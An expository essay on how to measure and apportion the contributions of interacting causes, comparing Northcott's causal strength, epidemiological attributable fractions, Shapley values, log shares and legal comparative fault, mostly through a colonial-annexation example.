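Many people have thought that interaction makes it meaningless to ask how much each cause mattered. In 2008 Northcott replied that interaction poses no special difficulty if we measure each cause by the difference it made. He defines the causal strength of a cause C for an effect E as

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

C₁ is the actual level of the cause, and C₀ is the contrast level, which may be the cause's absence or another alternative. W is the background, meaning everything else that influences the effect. The formula subtracts the effect we would have had with C₀ from the effect we actually had. If the effect either happens or doesn't, E is its probability.

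The background has to stay the same in both terms, as in a controlled experiment. If we tried to find how much a kick accelerated a ball by comparing the kicked ball with an unkicked one that a gust of wind blew along, we would be measuring the kick and the wind together.

Northcott's main example is the Nazi government in Germany. He names mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread anti-Semitism as three causes and supposes, purely for illustration, that with all three the probability of a Nazi government was 0.8.

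| Cause removed | Probability without it | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 |
| Hitler's charisma | 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Anti-Semitism | 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |

The causes interact strongly. With only one of them present, the probability would have been 0.05. We can still calculate each cause's strength and rank the causes, and on these figures unemployment mattered most. The three strengths add up to 1.8, although the probability they explain is 0.8.

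The philosopher Stephen Turner had raised a worry about the order in which we remove causes. If we remove unemployment first, the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1. Removing anti-Semitism next lowers it only to 0.05, so anti-Semitism seems to have hardly mattered. If we remove anti-Semitism first, the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and removing unemployment next lowers it to 0.05. The order is arbitrary, but it seems to decide how important each cause was.

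Northcott answers that we should compare each cause with the actual case and accept that its strength depends on the background. Unemployment has a strength of 0.7 when the other two causes are present and 0.25 when charisma is the only other one. These figures don't conflict, because they apply to different backgrounds. In Germany in 1933, both other causes were present, so the strength of unemployment was 0.7.

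He applies the same reasoning to Waterloo, where the British fought Napoleon's army to a standstill before the Prussians arrived. Suppose that neither army could have won alone, and count Napoleon's defeat as 1 and his escaping defeat as 0. Without the British, the outcome is 0, so their strength is 1 − 0 = 1. Without the Prussians, the outcome is also 0, so their strength is 1 as well. Both strengths would still be 1 if the British had brought ten times as many soldiers. Although soldiers are a common unit for the two armies, they can't be used to divide the credit because, as with the lightning, the victory is not a number of soldiers. If the outcome were instead the number of French soldiers killed, the British might well have a much greater strength than the Prussians.

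For the colonial power in the four-number table, which annexes 90 territories, the calculation is:

- technology: 90 − 20 = 70
- motive: 90 − 10 = 80

Together these come to 150 territories, from a total of 90. The excess of 60 is the same number as the interaction, and this is no coincidence. Each strength includes all the annexations that needed both causes, so adding the strengths counts those 60 territories twice. With two causes, the sum of the strengths minus the total effect always equals the interaction:

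(90 − 20) + (90 − 10) − (90 − 0) = 90 − 20 − 10 + 0 = 60

Northcott's invented example about earnings works the same way. Going to college raises a black person's earnings from 2 units to 3, and a white person's from 3 units to 7. For a white graduate, college and race each have a strength of 4, for a total of 8, but the graduate earns only 5 units more than a black person who didn't go to college. The difference of 3 is the interaction. Northcott thinks it is a mistake to picture causes as sharing a pie of fixed size. Their strengths can also add up to less than the whole effect. If Holmes and Watson had both fired fatal shots, Moriarty would have died even if one of them hadn't fired, so each shot would have a strength of zero.

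The subtraction also shows that interaction can't change which of two causes is stronger. Motive's effect exceeds technology's by 80 − 70 = 10 territories, the same as the gap between what each does alone, 20 − 10, because the 90 cancels out. Motive would still have been ahead by 10 if the power with both causes had annexed 30 territories or all 100. The table therefore supports Northcott's claim that interaction doesn't prevent us from ranking causes.

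### How the contrast changes the ranking

The ranking does depend on the contrasts, as Northcott's corn plants show. One plant of an expensive strain, treated with the best of three fertilizers, is 145 cm tall. If the contrasts are no genes and no environment, as before, the two causes tie at 145 cm each. The contrasts could instead be the other strains and fertilizers that the farmer could have used. With the other two fertilizers, the plant would have reached 100 cm on average, so the fertilizer has a strength of 45 cm. With the other two strains, it would have reached 137.5 cm on average, so the strain has a strength of 7.5 cm, one sixth that of the fertilizer.

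Even the strength of gravity as a cause depends on what it is compared with. Northcott notes that we could compare the Earth's gravity with no gravity or with the Moon's, and the answers would differ. In physics, people usually assume a comparison with zero without saying so, but historical causes seldom have an obvious zero.

Suppose that "old technology" in the four-number table means the equipment of 1870, and that with the equipment of 1830 a strongly motivated power would have annexed 5 territories instead of 20. Motive has a strength of 80 in either case, while technology has a strength of 85 compared with 1830 and 70 compared with 1870. Two historians could therefore rank the causes in opposite orders only because they had different years in mind.

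The outcome needs a contrast too. Asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton supposedly replied that that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than shops, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. Northcott's formula for causal strength contains a contrast for the cause but none for the outcome, so Northcott adds a condition for explanations. A change in the cause fully explains why the actual outcome occurred instead of a given alternative if exactly that alternative would have occurred with the cause at its contrast level.

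The question "why did the power annex 90 territories?" could mean three different things. In the table, technology explains why it annexed 90 rather than 20, because with old technology and the same motive it would have annexed 20. Motive explains why it annexed 90 rather than 10. Neither cause alone fully explains why it annexed 90 rather than none, since removing only one of them leaves some annexations.

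Northcott's political example, adapted from work by Sober and two colleagues, concerns a claim often made by Marxists. A government could choose among 30 policies, 5 radical and 25 conventional. Investors threaten to withdraw their money if it chooses a radical one, and the minister in charge picks a conventional one. Whether the threat or the minister explains the policy depends on which alternative the policy is compared with, though some people would say that the threat really determined it and the minister's choice was a detail. Without the threat, the minister would have chosen a radical policy, so the threat explains why the policy was conventional. With a different minister, the government would have adopted another of the 25, so the choice of minister explains why it adopted this conventional policy rather than another.

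In his 2012 chapter, Northcott proposes a score for explanations that are only partly successful. It is the probability of the actual outcome given the actual cause, plus the probability of the alternative outcome given the contrast level of the cause. A full explanation scores 2, and an irrelevant one often scores 1. He applies the score to the bombing of Hiroshima. As an explanation of why the bomb fell on 6 August 1945 and not a few days later, the good weather scores about 1.9, because in bad weather the Americans would very probably have waited a few days. Japan's refusal to surrender scores about 1.1, because a bombing a few days later would have been unlikely if Japan had been willing to surrender. If we ask instead why the first atomic bombing happened in 1945 and not years later, Japan's refusal scores higher than the weather.

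So we can't rank causes by studying the causes alone. Our interests may determine which contrast we choose, but once we have chosen it, the strength of a cause is a matter of fact. Northcott compares this with relative velocity. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it against the train or the ground, but both figures are objective.

### What causal strength cannot do

Northcott's measure lets us rank causes but not divide an outcome into shares. In the table, technology's strength is 78% of the 90 annexations and motive's is 89%. The first figure means that 78% of the annexations would not have happened without the new technology. Saying that technology "was responsible for 78% of the annexations" would wrongly suggest that other causes were responsible for only 22%.

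Northcott rejects crediting technology with the 10 territories it adds by itself, motive with its 20, and "interaction" with the other 60, partly because the amount credited to interaction would depend on which causes we list. Suppose the 10 territories required both quinine and machine guns. Technology gets 10 if we list it as one cause, but if we list quinine and machine guns separately, neither gets any, and the 10 territories become part of the interaction. Measuring causal strength doesn't make shares add up to 100%, but the next section examines rules that do.

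The measure also produces a tie whenever removing either cause would have reduced the outcome to nothing. If the colonial power would have annexed no territories without both new technology and a strong motive, each cause would have a strength of 90. The British and Prussians tie at Waterloo for the same reason. Northcott discusses theories in political science that name only necessary and sufficient conditions, such as the theory that democracy required a strong middle class and an aristocracy that was either weak or allied to it. Under such a theory, each necessary condition gets full credit, so nobody can say that one mattered more than another.

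When both causes were necessary, they made an equal difference to the outcome. People who feel that the larger army must have done more are asking about contributions, and a victory doesn't divide into those. A less extreme contrast can sometimes break the tie. Nobody can speak without a brain or without vocal cords, so the two tie if the contrast is their absence. But Northcott observes that a hoarse throat may reduce a person's speech only a little, while a major stroke may reduce it enormously. Few historians want to compare the colonial powers with Europeans who had no technology or no motives at all, so they don't have to accept a tie that depends on that comparison.

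We also shouldn't infer that a cause was important just because it was necessary. A necessary cause might raise the probability of an event only from 0 to 0.1, with later developments accounting for the rest, while an unnecessary one raises it from 0.1 to 0.9. Northcott uses this point to reject an old tradition in the philosophy of history that equated a cause's importance with its necessity.

A more serious problem is that every strength depends on an outcome that never happened. A farmer who wants to know what a fertilizer did can grow similar plants without it. A historian who wants to know how many Iraqi children would have survived without international sanctions, another of Northcott's examples, has to rely on death rates before the sanctions or in similar countries. Such comparisons can mislead. In London's cholera epidemic of 1849, people living on higher ground were less likely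 to catch the disease, but only because the low-lying districts had dirtier water. To learn what altitude did, we would have to compare places at different heights with equally dirty water.

A historian would know only one of the table's four numbers, the 90. To calculate technology's strength, she would have to estimate what a strongly motivated power would have annexed with old technology. For motive's strength, she would have to estimate what a weakly motivated power would have annexed with new technology. Suppose she puts the first figure between 10 and 25 and the second between 5 and 30. Subtracting these from 90 gives a strength of 65 to 80 for technology and 60 to 85 for motive. She can be confident that both causes mattered a great deal, but she can't say which mattered more. The ranking depends only on the two estimated figures, so even moderate uncertainty about them is enough to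 leave it unsettled.

The missing cells may also be vague. Europeans had many motives for taking colonies, so "a weak motive" could mean that traders had no interest in Africa, that governments didn't fear each other, or something else. Sober and Northcott agree that if it is unclear what would have happened otherwise, the size of the cause is equally unclear.

Northcott replies that a question can be hard to answer and still have an answer. He adds that controlled experiments also depend on claims about what would have happened otherwise, and that nobody rejects experiments for that reason. This succeeds as a defence of his definition, but it is less help to historians, who can't create the missing cell. Northcott thinks rough estimates are possible in at least some historical cases, but he admits the requirements for evidence are demanding. He suggests that this may be why historians so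 often tell a story instead of weighing causes.

### Where Lewontin and Northcott still disagree

Northcott doubts Lewontin's claim that nobody can assign quantities to the interacting causes of a single event. Much of their disagreement arises because they mean different quantities.

If the quantities in Lewontin's claim are shares, he and Northcott largely agree. Northcott thinks that a single case has no one correct apportionment, and his causal strengths don't add up to the whole. If the quantities are causal strengths, Lewontin's claim is false. The norm of reaction he recommended is enough to show this, because a causal strength is the difference between two points on it. Northcott makes the same point when he says that anyone who knows the norm can immediately calculate a whole range of strengths, though he adds that the norm may change if something else in the background does, such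 as the acidity of the soil.

What remains is a disagreement about how much a single strength tells us. Northcott thinks it is often all we need. In his example from 2006, a farmer has an old greenhouse and an old strain of plant, and can afford to replace only one of them:

| | Old greenhouse | New greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| **Old strain** | 4 | 6 |
| **New strain** | 8 | 2 |

The numbers are yields per plant. A new greenhouse would add 2 and a new strain would add 4, so the farmer should buy the new strain. An analysis of variance would instead suggest that only the greenhouse matters, because the two strains have the same average yield, 5, while the greenhouses average 6 and 4. The analysis goes wrong by including the yield of 2 from using both improvements together. The farmer can't afford both, so the right choice depends only on what each would add alone.

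The farmer's situation a year later shows why Lewontin wanted the whole table. The farmer now has the new strain and has saved enough for a greenhouse. Last year's calculation correctly showed that a greenhouse adds 2 to the yield, but with the new strain, a greenhouse would cut the yield from 8 to 2.

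## Rules that make the shares add up

Epidemiologists, who study patterns and causes of disease in populations, are used to percentages that add up to more than 100. Their usual measure is the attributable fraction, the proportion of an outcome that would not have occurred without a given cause. It equals the cause's strength, in Northcott's sense, divided by the size of the actual outcome. For the colonial power that annexes 90 territories, the attributable fraction is 78% for technology and 89% for motive. These add up to 167% because both include the 60 territories that needed both causes. Dividing the outcome into shares requires counting those territories only once. Several rules do this, but the share they assign to technology ranges from 11% to 78%.

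### Fractions that overlap

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year:

| | Non-drinker | Drinker |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-smoker** | 1 | 3 |
| **Smoker** | 4 | 12 |

If the people who both smoke and drink had not smoked, their cancer rate would have been 3 instead of 12, so 75% of their cases are attributable to smoking. If they had not drunk, it would have been 4, so 67% are attributable to alcohol. These shares add up to more than 100% because some of the cancers required both habits, and stopping either would have prevented them. A single case can have any number of necessary causes, so Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum of the fractions has no upper limit.

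The inherited disease phenylketonuria is an extreme example. People with the disease can't properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins, and its buildup can cause severe intellectual disability. The disability requires both the faulty gene and an ordinary diet, so a child who has the gene can avoid it by eating very little phenylalanine. The disability is therefore 100% attributable to genes and also 100% attributable to diet. Doctors make more use of the figure for diet, because they can change what a child eats.

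These totals are a problem only when someone subtracts from them. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40% was left. The 40% figure may have been too high, but Rothman and Greenland point out that this argument could not show that. An asbestos worker who smokes may get a cancer that needed both the asbestos and the cigarettes, and that cancer counts toward both shares.

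People can make a similar mistake about undiscovered causes. According to *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, some people have taken an attributable fraction of about 25% for the major breast cancer risk factors to mean that the other 75% of cases are unexplained. It would be wrong to conclude that undiscovered causes are responsible for only 75% of cases, since they may also have been necessary in the explained ones.

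*Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger, 2017) describes how a famous table encouraged this kind of arithmetic. In 1981 Richard Doll and Richard Peto estimated the proportions of American cancer deaths due to tobacco (30%), diet (35%) and about ten other factors. Their best estimates added up to 97%, and many people read the table as a division of the whole, even though Doll and Peto had warned readers not to add the figures. When Peto published almost the same figures in 1985, he gave the total as "200 or more" and explained that the known figures added up to about 100 only by coincidence.

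Attributable fractions can total more or less than 100%, depending on whether the causes help or hinder each other. The two bricklayers who got in each other's way laid 1,000 bricks. Without the faster man there would have been 500 bricks, and without the slower man 700, so their attributable fractions are 50% and 30%, a total of 80%. Krieger's claim that the fractions must exceed 100% whenever several causes contribute is therefore too strong.

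Epidemiologists who want a combined figure for several causes have to avoid double counting. *Quantifying the fatal and non-fatal burden of disease*, part of a worldwide study of what makes people ill, combines its fractions for three measures of poor growth in children by multiplying what each leaves over. For two causes with fractions a and b, the formula is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

In the cancer example this formula gives 1 − 0.25 × 0.33 = 92%, which matches the fall in the rate from 12 to 1 when neither habit is present. It works there because smoking multiplies the rate by four whether or not people drink. For the colonial power the formula gives 98%, although removing both causes would prevent all the annexations. The formula doesn't divide the combined figure between the two causes in either example.

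The shares add up to 100% without any arbitrary choice if we credit combinations of causes instead of single causes. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, imagine 35 cases of disease among people exposed to both tobacco smoke and asbestos. Of these, 21 (60%) needed both exposures, 9 (26%) needed only smoking, 4 (11%) needed only asbestos and 1 (3%) needed neither. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* offers a way to estimate such shares from published statistics.

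For the colonial power, the division would be 11% for technology alone, 22% for motive alone and 67% for the two together. This describes the table accurately, provided there was no territory for which technology alone and motive alone would each have been enough. But it won't satisfy someone who asked how much was due to technology, because it assigns two thirds of the outcome to the combination. The remaining rules all divide that 67%.

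### Adding the causes in order

The simplest rule introduces the causes one at a time and credits each with what it adds. If technology comes first, annexations rise from 0 to 10, and then to 90 when the motive becomes strong, so technology gets 11% and motive 89%. If motive comes first, annexations rise from 0 to 20 and then to 90, so motive gets 22% and technology 78%. The shares always add up to 100% because the steps add up to the total rise, but whichever cause comes second gets the whole interaction.

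Epidemiologists usually work in the other direction, by removing causes. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, trace the method to a 1995 paper by Eide and Gefeller. A sequential attributable fraction is the further reduction in disease from removing one cause after certain others have gone. If S stands for the causes already removed and j for the next one, *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* gives the formula

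fraction for j after S = fraction for S and j together − fraction for S

Removing the strong motive alone prevents 89% of the 90 annexations, and then removing the technology as well prevents the remaining 11%. Removing the technology first prevents 78%. A cause gets the same share whether we remove it first or add it last.

The order in which causes are removed can be a real plan. Suppose a health department intends to eliminate smoking and then, some years later, drinking. In the cancer example, ending smoking would reduce the rate from 12 to 3, and ending drinking would then reduce it from 3 to 1. The department should expect the second campaign to prevent 2 cases per 100,000 people a year, not the 8 it would expect from the ordinary attributable fraction for alcohol. The 2 is a forecast that could turn out to be right or wrong, and it depends on the order because the department plans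 to run the campaigns in that order.

Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, propose dividing the total by removing risk factors in sequence, and find that the results are clear even when the factors interact. But somebody has to supply the sequence, and it is hard to see where it should come from when nobody is planning to remove anything.

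Arriving last is a poor reason to give a cause all the credit for what two causes did together. If the power had been ambitious for decades before it acquired its new weapons, its annexations would have risen from 20 to 90 when the weapons arrived. A historian could truthfully say that 70 annexations followed the change in technology, but 60 of those 70 also needed the old ambition.

### The Shapley value

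If no order is better than another, we can average over all of them. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this in 1953 as a way to divide the gains when several players in a game cooperate. The Shapley value gives each player, or in this case each cause, its average added effect over all the orders in which the causes could be introduced:

- technology: (10 + 70) ÷ 2 = 40 territories, or 44%
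- motive: (20 + 80) ÷ 2 = 50 territories, or 56%

With two causes, this amounts to giving each cause what it adds alone plus half of the interaction. The general formula for cause i, when there are n causes, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of causes other than i, |S| is the number of causes in it, and v(S) is the outcome when only those causes are present. The second bracket is what cause i adds to them. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders of the causes in which those in S, and no others, come before i. The sum runs over every set S, including the empty one. If the outcome isn't zero with no causes present, the formula divides only the rise above that starting level.

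Epidemiologists use the same rule under another name. *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* explains that an exposure can have many sequential fractions and averaging them over every order gives a single figure, the average attributable fraction.

Shapley did not simply assume that an average would be fair. He proved that his is the only rule that meets four conditions:

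- The shares add up to the whole.
- Two causes that always add the same amount in the same circumstances get equal shares.
- A cause that never adds anything gets nothing.
- If we add two outcomes together, each cause's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two.

For the four-number table, we can derive the result from these conditions without averaging. We can treat the 90 annexations as three separate outcomes. Ten need only technology, so motive adds nothing and technology gets all 10. Another 20 need only motive, so motive gets all 20. The last 60 need both. Each cause adds none of those 60 by itself and all of them once the other is present, so the second condition requires a split of 30 each. Adding the shares gives 40 for technology and 50 for motive.

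The derivation gives each cause half because the two have identical effects on the 60 territories. If a rule must divide those territories using only the table, there is no basis in the table for favouring either cause. This is a sound argument for an equal split when a split is required, but it isn't evidence that technology produced 30 of the territories and motive the other 30.

It is hard to say what causal fact the average describes. Technology adds either 10 territories or 70, depending on the motive, and never 40. Its expected contribution would be 40 if the order of the two causes were chosen at random, but nobody randomly chose whether Europeans got their machine guns or their ambitions first.

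Two very different tables can also give the same Shapley values. Suppose new technology always added 40 territories and a strong motive always added 50, with no interaction. The shares would again be 44% and 56%, but a power that lost the technology would lose 40 territories, rather than the 70 it would lose in the original table. Someone who knew only the shares could not tell which loss to expect.

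Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* illustrates the same difficulty with two murders. In the first, two assassins shoot a man, and either bullet alone would have killed him. In the second, the victim is so hardy that it takes both bullets to kill him. Each shot has a causal strength of 0 in the first murder and 1 in the second, but the Shapley value gives each assassin a half in both. According to Bernstein, people can reasonably disagree about which pair contributed more. If causing a death means supplying enough energy for it, the first pair contributed more, because each of them supplied enough alone and each assassin in the second pair supplied only part of what was needed. If it means that the death depended on the shot, the second pair contributed more. The Shapley value doesn't settle this disagreement, since it treats the two murders alike.

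The rule also needs a lot of information. With five causes, averaging over the 120 possible orders requires the outcome for all 32 combinations of causes present and absent. *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD* (2026), a study of scarring in a common liver disease, estimated all 32. It divided an estimated effect among five features, including high blood sugar, a large waist and high blood pressure. Blood sugar ranked highest and blood pressure's share was negative, but no feature's share differed significantly from zero. Although the shares added up exactly, the study warns readers to treat the ranking as descriptive. The rule guarantees that the shares add up, even for a historian who has observed one outcome and imagined the other 31.

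### How the causes are counted

The most damaging objection to the Shapley value as a measure of causes is that the shares depend on how finely we divide them. Suppose a conquest needed both technology and motive, so each gets a half. If we divide technology into guns and quinine, both necessary, there are three causes. Each gets a third, and technology's total rises to two thirds. If we also divide the motive into greed, fear of rivals and national pride, all of them necessary, there are five causes and technology's total falls to two fifths, even though the conquest hasn't changed.

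The same thing happens with the four-number table, where it reverses the ranking. If guns and quinine are each useless without the other, the 10 territories that need only technology are split equally between them. The 20 that need only motive still go to motive. The 60 that need everything are split equally, with 20 each for guns, quinine and motive. Guns and quinine together then get 50, and motive gets 40.

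| | One technology | Guns and quinine listed separately |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology's Shapley share** | 40 (44%) | 50 (56%) |
| **Motive's Shapley share** | 50 (56%) | 40 (44%) |
| **Technology's causal strength** | 70 | 70 |
| **Motive's causal strength** | 80 | 80 |

The causal strengths don't change, because taking away all the technology has the same result however many items it contains.

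One solution is to choose the groups in advance. We could first divide the outcome between technology and motive, and then divide technology's 40 territories between guns and quinine. Game theorists have versions of the rule that work this way, and they would keep technology's share at 44%. But then whoever chooses the groups determines the shares. A historian who thought medicine and weapons differed as much from each other as from ambition would have no reason to group them.

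In Shapley's original problem, the number of players was usually clear, because they were people or parties who could each decide whether to cooperate. The number is harder to settle for "technology" and "motive", which are headings that historians use for convenience and can each cover any number of things.

### Shares of a multiplication

Some outcomes are found by multiplying their causes. If we measure capability as the probability that an agent is able to do some harm, and motive as the probability that it will do the harm if able, then the probability of harm is capability times motive. For example, suppose capability rises from 0.001 to 0.5 and motive from 0.1 to 0.5. The probability of harm then rises from 0.0001 to 0.25, a 2,500-fold increase.

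Capability has been multiplied by 500 and motive by 5. These factors are the same whichever change comes first. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, we can turn the multiplication into an addition:

log 500 + log 5 = log 2,500

or 2.70 + 0.70 = 3.40. Capability's share is 2.70 ÷ 3.40, or 79%, and motive's is 21%. On this scale the causes are additive, so no interaction is left over for anyone to assign.

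The Shapley value on the ordinary scale attributes 60% of the same change to capability, instead of 79%. Capability adds 0.0499 to the probability of harm if it rises first and 0.2495 if it rises second. The average is 0.1497, out of a total rise of 0.2499.

A log share is easiest to understand as a share of doublings. Multiplying something by 2,500 takes about 11.3 doublings, of which 9.0 came from capability and 2.3 from motive. This meets Sober's requirement of a common unit, since each doubling comes from one cause or the other. But a doubling from 0.0001 to 0.0002 counts as much as one from 0.125 to 0.25, although the second adds 1,250 times as much to the probability of harm. Counting doublings may well suit someone who wants to know how risk grew from negligible to serious, but probably not someone who wants to know where most of the expected harm comes from.

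Unlike Shapley shares, log shares stay the same when a factor is split, because factors that multiply don't interact on the log scale. If capability's 500-fold rise consists of a 5-fold improvement in tools and a 100-fold improvement in skill, the logarithms are 0.70 and 2.00. They still add up to 2.70, so capability still gets 79%. On the ordinary scale, treating tools and skill as separate causes raises capability's combined Shapley share from 60% to about 70%, because the Shapley value divides the three-way interaction equally among the causes, and two of the three are now part of capability.

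The weakness of log shares is the baseline. Suppose that motive started lower than 0.1 and everything else stayed the same:

| Motive at the start | Capability's log share | Capability's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | 60% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.000001 | 32% | 50% |

In every row, the starting probability of harm is tiny and the final probability is 0.25. Yet capability's log share falls by more than half, because motive has to double more times to reach 0.5. Few people could say with confidence whether an agent's initial willingness to do harm was one in a thousand or one in a million, but that difference moves the log shares from equal to clearly larger for motive. If motive started at zero, no number of doublings would get it to 0.5, and the log share would not exist. The four-number table also starts from zero, so it has no log shares either. Replacing the zero with a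 small number would make the shares depend on the number chosen.

Log shares also require the outcome to be a product of the causes. If the causes combine in some other way, they will usually interact on the log scale too, and we would again have to choose an order or take an average.

The rules sometimes give similar shares. In Rothman and Greenland's cancer example, smoking multiplies the rate by 4 and drinking by 3. Smoking's share of the rise from 1 to 12 is 56% under the log rule and 55% under the Shapley rule. In this example, the two causes have effects of similar size and the baseline is not close to zero. Questions about new or rapidly growing dangers tend to lack both features.

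### How courts divide damages

Courts have to reach a decision even when the causes interact. Under an old rule of American law, people whose own carelessness had contributed to an injury could recover no damages for it. According to Strassfeld, by the mid-1980s 44 states had adopted some form of comparative negligence, which instead reduces the damages based on how much the injured person was at fault. At least 16 states also had courts compare how much each party had caused the harm, in some cases or in all. This seemed especially useful when a manufacturer was liable for a defective product without having been careless, since courts then had no carelessness to compare with the customer's.

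In a 1977 Texas case, Hopkins was hurt when his pick-up truck accelerated unexpectedly on a bend. The carburettor was defective, but Hopkins had also removed it and reinstalled it badly. The state's supreme court said that in such cases a jury must find the percentages, "totalling 100 percent", by which the defect and the misuse contributed, but it did not explain how. Strassfeld found that the standard jury instructions were no more helpful.

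The percentages are easy to find when each party's share of the harm can be measured separately. If one company dumps 200 gallons of sludge in a cave and another dumps 800 gallons of the same sludge, Strassfeld would charge them 20% and 80% of the cleanup cost. If two bullets cause two separate wounds, each gunman can pay for the wound he caused.

The economists Mario Rizzo and Frank Arnold proposed a formula for the harder cases. It divides the risk that the causes would have created independently in proportion to the danger of each cause alone. It then splits the extra risk created by their combination equally. To apply this to the four-number table, we read each cell as the chance that any one territory falls. Technology alone gives a chance of 0.1 and motive alone 0.2, so the chance that at least one would succeed independently is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28. The actual chance with both is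 0.9, so the combination adds 0.62. Technology gets a third of the 0.28 and half of the 0.62, which is about 0.40, or 45% of the total. Motive gets the other 55%. These shares are close to the Shapley shares of 44% and 56% because both rules split the interaction equally.

Strassfeld objects that the formula measures how dangerous the causes generally are, when the court already knows that both contributed to this particular harm. He also rejects the equal split, arguing that two necessary causes can differ in importance because one may have been much easier to replace.

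His example is a fire at a Massachusetts railway depot. The railway had let a platform become soaked with oil, and a man called Casserly dropped a lit match on it. In 1898 the court held that Casserly's carelessness made the railway only a remote cause, following a rule of the time that favoured treating the last wrongdoer as the cause. Strassfeld reaches the opposite conclusion. Without Casserly's match, lightning or a spark from a locomotive might easily have started the fire, whereas the match would most likely have burned out harmlessly if there had been no oil. In Northcott's terms, the oil had the greater causal strength. This is a good reason to rank the oil first, but it doesn't settle what percentage the railway should pay.

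Strassfeld combines the causal comparison with an approach from the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law that some states had adopted. The Act tells juries to consider the nature of each party's conduct and how far it caused the damage. Relevant factors include whether people knew they were taking a risk, how large the risk was and what they were trying to achieve. Some of these have no bearing on how the harm came about. A driver who speeds to get an injured child to hospital and one who speeds for fun may contribute to identical collisions in the same way. Strassfeld doubts that any precise system is possible and thinks rough justice may be the best courts can hope for.

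Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, argues that both sides are partly right about whether causation comes in degrees. Whether some events together caused an effect is a yes-or-no matter, but each event can contribute to a different extent, which he measures using probabilities. He argues that defendants should pay only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the harm, because tort law exists to correct the injustice one person has done to another, not to punish wrongdoers or spread the cost of accidents. If a storm and a badly built wall together destroyed a neighbour's greenhouse, the builder would owe only part of its value, and the neighbour would bear the rest.

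So even on Kaiserman's view, someone's degree of contribution determines how much they owe only when combined with a theory of what the law is for. Someone who thought the law should ensure victims are compensated could accept everything he says about causation and still make the builder pay for the whole greenhouse. Except in cases like the sludge, the percentages courts announce are mainly judgements about fairness, although they also depend on facts about causes.

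Courts have a good reason to require that shares add up to 100%. They divide a sum of money, and if two defendants paid 78% and 89% of it, the victim would receive 167% of the loss. Historians aren't dividing a payment, so they can give each of two causes full credit for an annexation.

### Choosing a rule

People can legitimately choose a rule because it suits their purpose, as long as that purpose doesn't require the causes themselves to determine the shares. Two assassins who have to pay compensation can reasonably split it equally in both of Bernstein's murder examples. Business partners can use the Shapley value to divide a profit that none of them could have made alone, if they agree that its four conditions are fair. They should also agree on who counts as a partner, since a firm that entered the deal as two subsidiaries might otherwise collect two shares. A health department with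 a schedule can use the order in it. An analyst who wants to describe how a risk multiplied can use logarithms, and should report the baseline next to the percentage.

Shares are usually unnecessary for deciding what to change. Krieger recommends calculating what a particular change would achieve. She cites a study of New York City which estimated that a minimum wage of $15 an hour would have prevented between 2,800 and 5,500 premature deaths. That estimate could be wrong, but it doesn't depend on how many other causes of early death are listed or what share is assigned to each.

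She contrasts this with the County Health Rankings, an influential American project that gives social and economic factors a weight of 40%, health behaviours 30%, clinical care 20% and the physical environment 10%. The project's creators based the weights partly on expert opinion and partly on how much of the variation between counties each factor explained. In one test, the four factors together explained an average of 54% of the variation within states, ranging from 2.7% in Arizona to 87.2% in Wyoming. A published set of weights is a reasonable way to combine many measurements into one score, but a county council can't use it to work out whether a new clinic or a job-training scheme would save more lives.

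## When one cause changes the other

The calculations so far have changed either technology or motive and held the other fixed. To find technology's causal strength, for instance, we gave an ambitious colonial power old weapons and assumed that it would stay ambitious. But its new weapons may be one reason it was ambitious. In *Imperialism and Technology*, Headrick argues that a technological advantage is itself a motive for imperialism, because people who can coerce others are tempted to. If he is right, a power that lost its weapons might also lose some of its ambition, and we would have to decide whether to count that loss of ambition as part of the weapons' effect.

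Northcott's formula avoids the problem by holding everything else fixed. He concedes in a footnote that changing a cause generally changes the background too, but sets this aside as a technicality. In the colonial example, the change in background alters the answer. Suppose the power that annexes 90 territories became ambitious only because it had new weapons. If its ambition is held fixed, it would have annexed 20 territories with old weapons, so technology has a strength of 70. If its ambition is allowed to weaken, as it would have without the new weapons, it would have annexed none, so technology has a strength of 90.

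### How technology and motive can be connected

In the temptation Headrick describes, capability produces motive. He also cites the historian Michael Adas, who argued that Westerners took their technical superiority as proof of religious, cultural and even biological superiority over other peoples. Neither effect is inevitable. Headrick says no technology forces people to use it, and notes that the nuclear powers have avoided using their atomic weapons since 1945.

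Technology and motive may also strengthen each other. Headrick attributes the nineteenth-century revolution in firearms partly to rivalries and wars among Europeans and Americans. States that feared each other developed better guns, the guns made conquest in Africa more tempting, and competition for African territory may have given the same states more reason to arm.

Capability and motive may also have a common cause. According to Headrick, industrialisation gave Western countries both a huge demand for raw materials and the means of conquering the places that had them. He also calls the competitive nature of Western society the engine of both innovation and imperialism. In that case, technology and motive could grow together even if neither affected the other. If more capable AI systems tend to be more, or less, misaligned, the same explanations are possible.

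These structures can produce identical statistics. Suppose that 20% of colonial powers with old technology have a strong motive, compared with 80% of those with new technology. Using the four-number table, the average number of annexations is

- old technology: 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 0 = 4
- new technology: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74

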